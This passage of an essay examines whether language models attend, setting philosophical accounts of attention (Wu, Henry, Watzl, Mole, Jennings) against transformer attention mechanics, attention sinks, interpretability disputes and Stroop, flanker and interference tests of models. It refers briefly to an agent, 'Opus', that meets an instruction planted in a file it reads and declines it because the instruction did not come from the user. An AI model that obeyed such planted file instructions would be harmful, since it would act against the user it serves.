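Buehler had earlier criticised the other half of Wu's original claim, that we attend only to what we select for action. *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* gives the example of watching traffic when a bright advertisement flashes on. The advertisement captures your attention for an instant, without your moving your eyes, and then your attention returns to the traffic. You seem to have attended to the advertisement without doing anything about it.

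Wu suggested that some response always occurs, even if it is only keeping an image in mind or becoming conscious of something. Buehler objects that neither has to happen, and that if they count as responses, a great deal of inattentive processing will count as attention. So Wu's account must either exclude captured attention or count too much processing as attention.

The recent version avoids the first half of Buehler's dilemma because it no longer says that attention requires a response. Researchers can therefore use it to show that a machine attends, but not that it doesn't. The second half still applies because the sufficient condition also depends on what counts as a response. If any change to an internal representation counts, one layer of a neural network could "respond" to the layer before it, and almost every network would attend. Anyone who uses Wu's standard should therefore specify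 the response in advance and choose something that the whole system does, such as issuing a command.

Whether Wu's account excludes simple filters also depends on whether their responses are actions or reflexes, which involve no selection by the agent. The account excludes a coffee filter because what the filter retains does not guide it in doing anything. A program that sorts email into an inbox and a junk folder is harder to exclude, since the contents of a message do guide what the program does. In Wu's 2014 version, an action has to be something that "need not be done", and Wu accepts that a response the agent could not have avoided would be a reflex.

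Wu also suggests that noise in the brain makes such responses less common than one might think. But noise cannot be what separates a machine that attends from one that doesn't, since adding a random draw to a thermostat would not enable it to attend. A more useful test, and the one needed for Opus, is to change only the task and see whether the selection changes. A mail sorter with one fixed rule fails this test. Wu doesn't state the requirement this way, but this version excludes simple filters without our having to decide whether a machine has free will.

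### Whether attending is itself an action

Henry, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, raises a different difficulty for Wu: if every action requires attention, action turns out to be impossible. If attending is itself an action, it requires a prior act of attending, which requires another, without end. If attending is a reflex, the agent doesn't do the selecting, so on Wu's account what follows isn't an action either.

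Replying to Henry, Wu avoids the regress by treating attention as only part of an action, because a part of an action does not need a prior act of selection. Wu explains that "action" in the slogan "selection for action" means a response, which is another part of the action, and that attention is the input state that guides this response. Wu also holds that the agent's intention settles the competition between inputs. For a machine, it is therefore enough that the task makes one input guide the response, and we don't have to find a separate inner component that selects among the inputs.

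Henry expects this answer and thinks it conflicts with the neuroscience. In experiments on monkeys, researchers show two stimuli within the region a single neuron responds to. Suppose the neuron fires 40 times a second for a red bar alone and 10 times for a green one. With both present, it fires at an intermediate rate, perhaps 25. If the monkey then attends to the green bar, the rate falls towards 10, as if the red bar were absent. According to biased competition theory, stimuli compete like this throughout the visual system, the current task biases the competition, and attention is the outcome. Henry infers that attention is partly a change in how the animal represents the scene, whereas Wu seemed to treat such changes as effects of attention.

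Wu thinks much of this disagreement is about terminology, and on both accounts a task can settle a competition without an inner selector. But an investigator using Wu's account would check which representation guides the machine's response, while one using Henry's would check whether the task has changed the representations themselves. A system could pass Wu's test and fail Henry's, for instance by representing both remarks equally well but using only one.

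### Setting priorities

In *Structuring Mind*, Watzl describes attending as the activity of regulating a priority structure, which is the arrangement of your perceptions, thoughts and feelings by priority. Watzl compares this structure to a newspaper, which puts some stories on the front page and others at the back. Attending in this sense doesn't require a response.

The basic relation is "has at least as much priority as", which we can write as ≥. One state has strictly more priority than another if a ≥ b holds and b ≥ a does not. If both hold, the two states have equal priority. Suppose you are reading, with music in the background and a mild wish for coffee. Your priorities might be:

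reading > music > coffee

A moment later they might be:

coffee > reading > music

You still see the page and hear the music, but your attention has changed. A priority structure can also be flat, with everything at equal priority, as when someone on holiday takes in a whole landscape. Watzl distinguishes this from having no priority structure, just as a person who is indifferent between all options differs from a thing that has no preferences because it has no mind.

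In *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, Watzl describes two forces that shape these priorities. The passive force is salience, as when a phone beeps in a cinema and draws your attention against your will. The active force comes from motivation, including your goals, intentions and judgements about what matters. Watzl compares attending to swimming in a strong current, where you are doing something even if you don't end up where you wanted.

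These forces make behaviour flexible, which Watzl takes to be the function of attention. On this view, an earthworm has no attention and must react to the same stimulus in the same way. A bumblebee distinguishes flower colours more finely when it expects a lot of nectar, and less finely when a spider is nearby. Its behaviour therefore depends on its motivation and on what else is happening around it, as well as on the flower.

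Watzl uses the earthworm to argue against the idea that attention exists to protect a brain with limited capacity. If that were its function, an earthworm would need a great deal of attention, because its brain can process so little. This argument is not decisive, because a defender of the capacity theory could reply that an earthworm also takes in little information and can do few things with it, so its small brain may not be overloaded. The argument also relies on the claim that earthworms lack attention, which needs its own evidence.

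A stronger argument concerns minds with much greater capacity than ours. Watzl thinks that if your working memory could hold 400 items instead of about four, or your mind had the processing power of all of Google's servers, you would need attention even more, because you would have more information to organise and would still have to determine what was relevant now. Augustine thought that God sees everything without turning his attention from one thing to another, but Watzl's example suggests that even a being with limitless capacity would need priorities if it had to act on what it saw in a changing world. So a computer's greater capacity to store or process information is no reason to think that it has no use for attention.

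On Watzl's account, a machine that attends must have several states at once and rank them by priority. Both new events and its current goals must be able to change the ranking. Watzl adds that attention does this "without changes to the organism's setup" and without changes to its beliefs and desires. In a neural network, this excludes the changes that training makes to the weights. Training might produce a system that can set priorities, but the system attends only if it adjusts them while it runs. Watzl also treats attending as a continuing activity, like walking, whereas selecting can be finished, like walking to the shop. A single successful selection could satisfy Wu's condition, but it would be weak evidence of the activity that Watzl describes.

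This account excludes the coffee filter more clearly than Wu's does. A filter discards whatever it does not let through, but a state with low priority remains part of the structure and can gain priority later. The bee needs to keep track of the spider even while the flower has priority. A machine that deleted everything irrelevant to its current task would be filtering, and it could not recover that information if the task changed.

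Watzl doesn't define priority, on the grounds that any definition would be circular or open to counterexamples, and thinks we should accept attention as a basic feature of the mind. In the discussion of Henry's paper, Watzl adds that attention's role in action is not essential to it, so a selective orientation could in principle have no use at all. Evidence that a machine's states function as a priority structure would therefore support the claim that it attends. On a purely functional account, such evidence could establish the claim by definition, but on Watzl's view it could not.

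### Working in unison

Mole proposes that someone attends to a task when the mental resources relevant to that task work together on it and none of them is being used for anything else. On this account, attention is not a process of any kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it to unison in an orchestra, which consists in how all the players play together and is not produced by any particular player. The relevant resources vary from task to task, so it would be a mistake to look for one mechanism of attention in a brain or a machine.

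By this standard, a machine attends to a task only if it devotes its relevant capacities to the task and keeps them free of irrelevant processing. Mole accepts that full attention is therefore rare. Yair Levy objects that listening always requires some attention, though people can listen more or less attentively, and Mole's theory seems to count most listening as only partial attention. Applied to machines, the theory risks counting too much as attention. All of a calculator's processing serves the sum, because it has nothing else to do. The theory excludes calculators and coffee filters only because it concerns tasks that someone performs with understanding. We therefore have to decide whether a machine understands its task before we can decide whether it attends to it.

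### What "subject" requires

Each of these accounts attributes attention to a subject, a person or a mind, which could reintroduce the assumption of consciousness. Jennings defines attention as prioritisation by a subject, whether or not it leads to action. The subject is a self with the causal power to direct attention, and in people the prefrontal cortex is an important part of the larger system involved. Jennings therefore doesn't count automatic selection as attention. If Opus repaired the log only because training had made repairs its habitual response to remarks about damage, its selection might satisfy Wu's account but would not satisfy Jennings's.

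Jennings notes that Wu and Watzl also call attention a "subject-level" phenomenon and takes them to mean a subject of experience. If so, a machine would have to be conscious to count as attending under any of the three accounts. Jennings does say that attention doesn't require consciousness, but on the grounds that we can attend to things we are unaware of. Like the evidence from blindsight, this leaves open whether a system that attends must be conscious of something else.

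The word "subject" need not imply experience. The accounts need it to distinguish selection by the whole system from selection by one of its parts. A neuron in your eye can select light of a certain colour without your selecting anything. Wu requires the agent to stand in a psychological relation, such as perceiving or remembering, to the state that guides a response, but doesn't require that state to be conscious. Watzl is inclined to think that a state belongs to the subject, and not merely to one of its subsystems, partly because a single network of priorities connects it to the subject's other states. One could in principle look for this kind of organisation in a machine.

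For a functional attribution, then, the subject can be the system whose behaviour the selection guides. This is a choice about how to use the accounts, and Watzl in particular might not accept it. The selected information must affect what the system does as a whole, and in Jennings's version the system's own control must also explain why that information was selected. A response by the whole system is not enough, however. Jennings mentions a worm that uses hydrogen peroxide to detect light and then moves away from the light. The entire animal responds, but it could plausibly do so without attention. It would count as attending only if it also showed some of the flexibility that Wu and Watzl find in bees.

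### Whether "attention" names one thing

These disagreements may persist because there is no single phenomenon to define. In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) argue that "attention" has too many meanings to justify a single term. They also object that psychologists use the word both for what they want to explain and for the processes meant to explain it. Saying that someone noticed a sound because they attended to it explains nothing if "attending" just means noticing.

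In *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, Wu (2025) accepts part of this complaint, agreeing with the vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz that researchers should often stop treating attention as a mechanism. But Wu thinks the confusion comes from applying the word to many different mechanisms, and that it clears up if researchers treat attention as the thing to be explained. Different mechanisms could then produce attention in a person listening to speech, a bee choosing a flower and perhaps a machine reading a file. This answers the charge that the word is used for both the explanation and what it explains. It is less effective against the charge that the word has too many meanings, because Watzl and Jennings also treat attention as something people do, but disagree with Wu about automatic selection and about whether attention has to guide anything.

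If Hommel and colleagues are right, there is no single answer to whether Opus attends. But the user's request either determined which remark guided Opus's commands or it didn't, whether or not we call the result attention.

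## What the attention operation in a transformer does

The user's request could determine which remark guided Opus's commands only if information passed from one part of Opus's input to another. In a transformer, only the attention operation moves information between tokens, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* If Opus is a transformer, like most current language models, the remark about the damaged log could affect a command only through this operation. But the operation could be necessary for attending to the remark without itself attending to anything, just as the optic nerve is necessary for attending to what we see but does not itself attend.

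### Queries, keys and values

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for translating text. The transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers (512 in the paper's base model). The attention operation multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what would be useful at a position, the key describes what the position offers, and the value is what it contributes. These descriptions are only an aid to intuition, because training sets the matrices and nobody assigns them a meaning.

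To update one position, the operation compares its query with the key at every position. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives a higher score when they match well. It then divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the keys, and applies softmax, the function that also produces a model's next-token probabilities. This gives a set of attention weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted accordingly. For all positions at once, the formula is:

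Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and QKᵀ is the table of all their scores.

Suppose the keys have length 64, so that √d is 8, and one query has scores of 16, 8 and 0 with three keys. The scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this total gives weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If each value were a single number instead of a vector, say 10, 4 and 0, the output would be:

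0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 4 + 0.090 × 0 ≈ 7.63

Without the scaling, the first weight would be over 0.999 and the output almost exactly 10. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because long vectors tend to produce large scores, and they suspected that such extreme weights would make the gradients too small to train the model effectively.

The output, 7.63, is a weighted average of the three values. Softmax gives every finite score a weight above zero, so even the worst match contributes something. The model computes new attention weights for every input, unlike the weights learned in training, which stay fixed afterward.

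### Heads, layers and cross-attention

A head is one such calculation with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer eight heads because a single head averages everything together, which blurs different kinds of information. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by another learned matrix. A small network then processes each position separately. Their translation model had six layers for reading and six for writing. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 126 layers and 16,128 heads.

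Each layer adds its results to the vector at each position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this running total to a memory that the heads can read from and write to. One of its examples is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If the text so far is "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" puts its weight on "sat", the word that followed the first "cat", and makes "sat" more probable as the next word.

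In all the cases so far, the queries, keys and values come from the same text. Engineers call this self-attention. The translator also used cross-attention, in which the queries come from the translation in progress and the keys and values come from the original sentence, so each new word can draw on the whole original. Most current language models have no separate part for reading the input. The request, the file's contents and the commands form one sequence, and self-attention connects them.

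When it produces text, such a model also masks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Information can therefore pass only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the database task, the request comes before the file, so the model's representation of each remark can reflect the request. If the request came after the file, it could change only what later positions took from the remarks. An experimenter could compare the two orders to separate the effects that Wu and Henry emphasise, namely the request's effect on how the model represents a remark and its effect on how the model uses that remark.

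### Attention sinks

A token can receive a large attention weight without being important. An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of the weight although it carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 200 studies of this pattern. In language models the sink is usually the first token, which is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their weight on average. In the Llama 3.1 family, they made up 46% of heads in the smallest model, 73% in the middle one and 78% in the largest.

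The usual explanation is that attention weights have to add up to 1, even when no token is useful to a head. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a head can put its weight there and contribute almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the first token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest.

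*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses the effect as a formula. If the first token has a value of about zero and receives weight a, then:

output ≈ (1 − a) × (weighted average of the other values)

The weight on the first token thus controls the size of the head's output. Suppose we add a first token with a scaled score of 5 and a value of 0 to the worked example. It would take 0.93 of the weight and reduce the output from 7.63 to 0.53. The other three tokens would keep the same proportions among themselves, but the largest weight would now indicate how little the head was contributing.

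Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models need a sink for some tasks. One such task is to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model can get its error close to zero only if it puts nearly all its weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do this at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink by replacing softmax with a function that does not make the weights add up to 1.

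Softmax may not be the only cause of sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Mamba, a type of model that does not use softmax attention. Ran-Milo had listed Mamba as free of sinks. Sinks are also hard to remove. In a test described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), engineers gave a model a separate, learnable place to put unneeded attention weight. Some heads used it, but in others the first token remained the main sink.

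A model's output can depend heavily on a token even when the model has not selected any information from it. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which the beginning marker always came first, and then removed it. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%. In Gemma 7B, changing a single word from "greatest" to "best" disturbed the representations of other words much more when the marker was missing. Barbero and colleagues conclude that sinks stop the model from mixing its information too thoroughly. The marker therefore has a large effect on the output even though the output is not about the marker.

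According to a recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), sinks encode global information that shapes the output, rather than being inert. In a model that masks later positions, the first token cannot carry information about the text that follows it. But sinks also form on punctuation and image patches, which can come later in the input, so sinks are not necessarily empty.

### Whether the weights explain the output

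Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret, and researchers often explained a prediction by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mostly studied recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text in order and carries information from word to word.

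One of Jain and Wallace's networks gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, or almost certainly negative, and put a large weight on the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same score. They also compared the attention weights with a measure of how much the prediction would change if each word changed slightly. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement for film reviews was only 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. A likely reason is that a recurrent network spreads information about "waste" to neighbouring words before it applies the attention weights, so it can recover the same information from several places.

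In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that finding alternative weights does not make the original ones irrelevant. The network computed its own weights with parts that had been trained together, whereas Jain and Wallace substituted weights by hand, separately for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention weights provide "an explanation; not the explanation".

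They also tested whether the attention weights contained useful information. They gave a simple network, which saw each word without its context, a fixed set of weights for each film review. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with weights from the original recurrent network. It was only 0.700 with weights from a network they had trained to make similar predictions using different weights. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words mattered. But on some other tasks, attention made little difference. When they forced a network that sorted news articles to weight every word equally, its score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

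Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position in the early dispute, concluding that attention weights are only a noisy guide to importance. This seems to be the fairest verdict. The problem is worse in a transformer because, by the later layers, the vector at each position already contains information from many other positions. A large weight on the position of the word "log" in a late layer may therefore transmit information that came from the user's request.

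Millière and Buckner conclude that looking at attention patterns is not enough and that researchers have to intervene on the network. In activation patching, researchers run a model on a sentence such as "The capital of France is", save its internal states, and run it again with "Germany" in place of "France". They then repeat the Germany run, replacing one internal state with the corresponding state from the France run. If the model answers "Paris", that state carried information that determines the answer. In ablation, a simpler method, researchers switch off an attention head and measure how performance changes.

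These methods have shown that some attention patterns affect the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention patterns are often causally important, even when another pattern could have produced a similar result. But *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a drop in performance after a head is switched off, or ablated, is not enough to show causal importance. One common ablation method acts after the layer has mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it doesn't isolate the intended one. With proper controls, five heads had larger effects than comparison heads, but the evidence that they served a specific task was not robust.

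Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested attention weights directly in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They began with evidence that small words and punctuation help a model keep track of context, such as the finding that inserting commas at clause boundaries improved some predictions. They then added a constant to the attention scores of all such tokens, which raised the attention weight on them by 16–24%. This made no difference in two models, had mixed effects in a third and may have done harm in a fourth. They argue that these tokens help through the information in their vectors rather than the amount of weight they receive.

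The experiment used small models, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and confirmed the increase in weight only over short distances. It also changed every attention head at once, which might conceal the effect of a few important ones. Even so, it is good evidence that putting more weight on useful tokens does not by itself make a model use them better.

A more precise method is to cut a single connection. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) examines heads that connect a word for a cultural identity with an item earlier in the text. The experimenters set the score for that connection to minus infinity, so the head cannot pass information along it. As a control, they cut the connection between the same item and an unrelated identity. Researchers with access to Opus's internal states could do the same with the connections between its commands and each of the two remarks.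 If Opus still repaired the log when no information from the remark could reach its commands, directly or through other tokens, then the remark did not guide them.

### Comparisons with human attention

Attention weights might also resemble human attention directly. Where people look while reading is a rough measure of what they attend to. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) compared this measure with the attention patterns of transformers in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* They used recordings of the eye movements of 12 people, who read film reviews to judge the sentiment and Wikipedia sentences to identify relationships between things. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and T5, which are now several generations old.

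The average attention weights in the final layer had little or no correlation with how long people looked at each word. A measure called attention flow had correlations of around 0.4 to 0.6. It treats the weights in successive layers as the capacities of connected pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the end. So a comparison with people has to account for how the layers work together.

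The higher correlations are still weak evidence of a shared form of attention. For the film reviews, a list of how rare each word is in English predicted people's gaze better than attention flow did. People look longer at rare words, and a model could match this without tracking what the reader is trying to find out. Training BERT further on the readers' task didn't bring its attention closer to theirs, and the models matched ordinary reading better than reading for a specific purpose. These models failed to reproduce the part of human attention that depends on the reader's goal, though nobody had given them that goal as an instruction, as a user does with Opus.

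*From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) lists three features of human attention that the transformer's operation lacks: its capacity is limited, people can direct it from the top down according to their goals and expectations, and they do so intentionally. The limited capacity matters least here if Watzl is right that a mind with unlimited capacity would still need priorities.

Zhao and colleagues are partly mistaken about top-down control. They describe the allocation of weight in a transformer as entirely driven by data and shaped only by past learning. Training fixes the matrices, but the queries and keys also depend on the current input, which includes the user's request, so a different request can change the attention weights without further training. The operation does, however, lack a special place for goals. It processes the request and the instruction about the kernel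 in the same way, as tokens with queries, keys and values, so any difference in their authority has to come from what the model has learned about the text and the markers around it.

Gros (2025) describes a related difference in *From generative AI to the brain*. Neuroscientists usually study how higher brain regions generate a top-down signal separately from how that signal changes activity in sensory regions. A transformer has no such division, because engineers train all its parts together. Gros argues that neuroscience should study the two processes together, and doesn't consider the transformer's lack of division a defect. Wu's account doesn't require a separate controller either. But without one, control is harder to test for, because researchers have no single part they could disable to see whether selection continues.

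### One head and the whole system

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revives the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 warning about "wishful mnemonics", names that programmers borrow from human psychology for parts of their programs. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needed to be shown. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Mitchell adds that such names can mislead experts as well as the public, and Montemayor applies the warning to the word "attention".

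If we rename the attention operation G0034, we are left with a weighted average whose weights depend on how well parts of the input match. By Wu's standard, a single head does not attend. It gives some weight to every position it can access, in parallel, and passes on a blend. No response of the whole system depends on that blend alone, because the model combines it with the outputs of many other heads and passes the result through further layers. One head might give most of its weight to the remark about the log and another to the remark about the kernel, but neither would have determined what Opus did.

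Opus as a whole either issues the command to save the version number or doesn't, so its response can depend on one remark and not the other even though each attention head spreads its weight over both. This is selection in Wu's sense if the remark guides the command, even if no individual head favours that remark.

Opus's treatment of the kernel instruction also shows why its attention weights could be misleading. Opus wrote that it would ignore the instruction because it was not from the user. It had to use information about the instruction to write that, so some heads must have transmitted that information, perhaps with large weights. Someone who saw those weights might conclude that Opus had attended to the instruction. On Wu's account it had, for the purpose of writing that sentence, but it had not selected the instruction to guide its commands. The weights alone don't distinguish using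 the instruction to write about it from using it to guide commands.

Watzl's account seems to fit the operation better, although thousands of separate rankings of positions do not amount to a single priority structure. Within one head, weights such as 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 rank the positions. The ranking can change with new input while the learned matrices stay the same, and a token with a low weight now can receive a high one later because the model keeps its key and value. But each head has its own ranking, and in many heads the token with the highest weight contributes almost nothing.

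They could help to produce such an ordering, however. If the request consistently raised the influence of relevant information across the system, and lowered it again when the request changed, Opus would have something much closer to what Watzl describes. The ordering would depend on how strongly each piece of information affected later processing, which researchers can measure by intervening on that information. It might not match the attention weights in any head, and a model with no attention operation could also have such an ordering.

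## Tests of selection when information conflicts

If the user's request controls what a model selects, it should still do so when something else in the input favors a different response. Psychologists test this in people with conflict tasks, where a habit and an instruction lead to different answers. In the Stroop task, which J. Ridley Stroop published in 1935, you might see the word RED in blue ink and have to name the ink color. Reading is so automatic that you have to overcome the tendency to say "red" in order to answer "blue".

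If the word had been BLUE, you could have answered correctly just by reading it. Psychologists call an item congruent when the habit and the instruction give the same answer, and incongruent when they differ. Only incongruent items show whether the task determines which information guides the answer, so they are the ones that test attentional control. The cost of the conflict is known as interference:

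interference = accuracy on congruent items − accuracy on incongruent items

Interference also slows people's responses. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so researchers measure its accuracy and the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

### Coloured words in pictures

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, reported that leading language models failed the Stroop task as word lists grew longer. They showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images containing between one and forty words and asked for either the words or their colours. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in incongruent lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten, 22% in lists of twenty and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% at twenty words and 24%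 at forty. People stay at about 95% even in tests that last an hour.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* that the models were nearly perfect at reading the words and at naming the colours of strings of Xs. They could therefore see the colours and keep their place in a list. They had trouble when they had to keep naming colours while each item was itself a colour word.

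The 2025 preprint's conclusion that transformers lack executive control, the ability to hold behaviour to a goal against habit, is too strong. Given lists of five words, GPT-4o read the words when asked to read and usually named the colours when asked for colours, so the instruction did govern its selection. The abstract of the published version, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, fits the results better. It describes a fundamental limit on resolving conflict "across extended contexts". It is less clear whether the limit is fundamental. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) used a set of 4,410 conflict tasks, including versions of Stroop's, and concluded that more computation resolves such conflicts. Patel himself told Dolan that more training data would probably let models cope with longer lists.

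GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024. In September 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and TechRadar reports that these did only slightly better. These three appear to be the newest commercial models with published Stroop results, but they are older than the models that did the database tasks. It is therefore unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on a forty-word list.

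Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, investigated why written words influence these models so strongly. They made 100 images by writing each of ten colour words in each of ten ink colours. One of the models they tested, CLIP, turns images and captions into vectors and scores how well they match. When the word and ink colour differed, CLIP picked the right caption 97.8% of the time if the captions described the word, but only 20% of the time if they described the ink. When a scrambled nonsense word replaced the colour word, CLIP picked the right ink colour about 78% of the time. Written words also changed CLIP's internal representation of an image more than ink colours did.

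CLIP is a poor test of attentional control because it computes an image's vector separately from the captions, so a question about ink cannot change how it represents the image. The result shows how strong the competing response is, but not whether a task could overcome it.

The study also tested six older models that do answer questions, using the deliberately ambiguous prompt "What color is the word in this image?" The question could refer to the ink or to the colour that the word names, but the study counted only answers containing the ink colour as correct. A model that answered "red" to the word RED in blue ink may have taken the question to be about the colour named. Clearer wording did not always help. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink in 60% of incongruent images when asked directly for the ink colour, but in only 31.1% when also told to ignore the word. Across further wordings its accuracy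 ranged from 24% to 97%. At 97% the ink clearly determined its answers, so the lower scores show fragile control rather than an inability to select the ink, and a score from a single wording is weak evidence of what the model can do.

### The same conflict in text

Many language models cannot take images, so researchers replace the ink colour with a written label. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave such a version to 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 0.926 on congruent items to 0.555 on incongruent ones, an interference of 0.371. People's accuracy on the ordinary version, with coloured words, fell from 0.976 to 0.925, an interference of 0.051. The models answered with the distracting word on 37.6% of incongruent items, which accounts for about 85% of their errors, so most errors came from following the wrong information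 rather than answering at random.

The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did much better. Their interference exceeded the human figure by 0.043 (95% interval −0.031 to 0.142), so it may have been no greater than people's. But nine is a small sample, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between size and interference across all the models. Both models in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) scored 100% on a similar task, in which a sentence stated a word and the colour of its ink.

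This task differs from Stroop's, in which a person has to hold back from reading the word to name the ink colour. A model given "the word RED in blue ink" has to read to identify either colour, because both are given as words, and it could answer correctly by copying whichever colour name comes just before "ink". Shortcuts like this are easy to miss. *Logical subspace in LLMs* reports that in an early version of a separate reasoning test, a program could get 800 out of 800 items right by answering "true" whenever the word in question had appeared earlier.

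It is also difficult to compare results on the text version with human performance, because no humans took it. But the lack of a perceptual conflict matters less for judging a language agent. Opus had to select between two remarks in a file, which is closer to selecting between two labels than to naming the colour of ink.

### Letters that point the wrong way

The flanker task needs less adaptation, because people normally do it with letters. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) told models to give one response if the middle letter of a string was X or C, and another if it was B or V. In XXCXX every letter calls for the same response, but in BBCBB the outer letters, or flankers, call for the wrong one. They tested two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*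 (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which used 32 strings with 30 variants of the prompt so that the results do not depend on one wording.

The models were almost always right on congruent strings but got about 40–60% of incongruent strings right, compared with 93–96% for people. On incongruent strings, guessing between the two possible responses would score about 50%, and always following the flankers would score zero. Even when a model answered correctly, it tended to give the correct response a lower probability if the flankers conflicted with the target.

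However, de Langis and colleagues suggest that the models might fail because they have trouble with the idea of a centre, rather than with attentional control. A model that looked at the wrong letter would still do perfectly on congruent strings, where any letter gives the right response. One could test this explanation by surrounding the target with letters that have no assigned response. A model that still failed would be having trouble finding the centre.

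Low interference can be misleading too. A model that guesses on every item shows no interference, because it does equally badly on congruent and incongruent items. Hou and colleagues gave 54 models a flanker task and found that average interference was only 0.065 above the human level, a difference that was not reliable. Among the 18 models that did better than chance on congruent items, average interference was 0.319 above the human level.

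Letting models reason in text before answering removed most of the problem. De Langis and colleagues found that accuracy on incongruent strings rose from 47.1% to 91.0% for Llama 3.1 8B when they used a version trained to reason, and from 63.8% to 98.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models often wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning, and wrote just as much when the flankers agreed with the target.

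Patel does not accept such success as evidence of executive control. He told Dolan that a model which reasons step by step or writes code is avoiding the Stroop task, like a person who blurs their vision to keep from reading the words. The comparison is fair for code that extracts colours from an image, since the code never processes the competing word. It is less fair for reasoning, because a model that writes out the letters and then picks the middle one has processed the flankers and used the instruction to select the letter that guides its answer. This is slow, but the whole system does the selecting, and a claim that an agent attends is about the whole system.

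### Old values that intrude

In proactive interference, something you learned earlier gets in the way of remembering what replaced it, as when you give someone your old phone number. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with long lists in which 46 categories kept receiving new values. "Visual art", for example, might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat. At the end the model had to give the latest value for every category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly as follows:

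accuracy ≈ a − b × log(number of updates)

The values of a and b differ from model to model. On this pattern, going from 10 updates to 20 lowers accuracy as much as going from 100 to 200. Many of the wrong answers were earlier values from the same category, although under heavy load the models also produced values that had never appeared. People's accuracy also falls at first, but then levels off.

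Longer lists could be harder for other reasons, so Wang and Sun also kept the length fixed and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with all 46, so length can't be the only cause. Each of the two categories had over a hundred old values, which suggests that old values alone are not enough to make a model fail, and that the model failed when it had to keep many answers apart at once.

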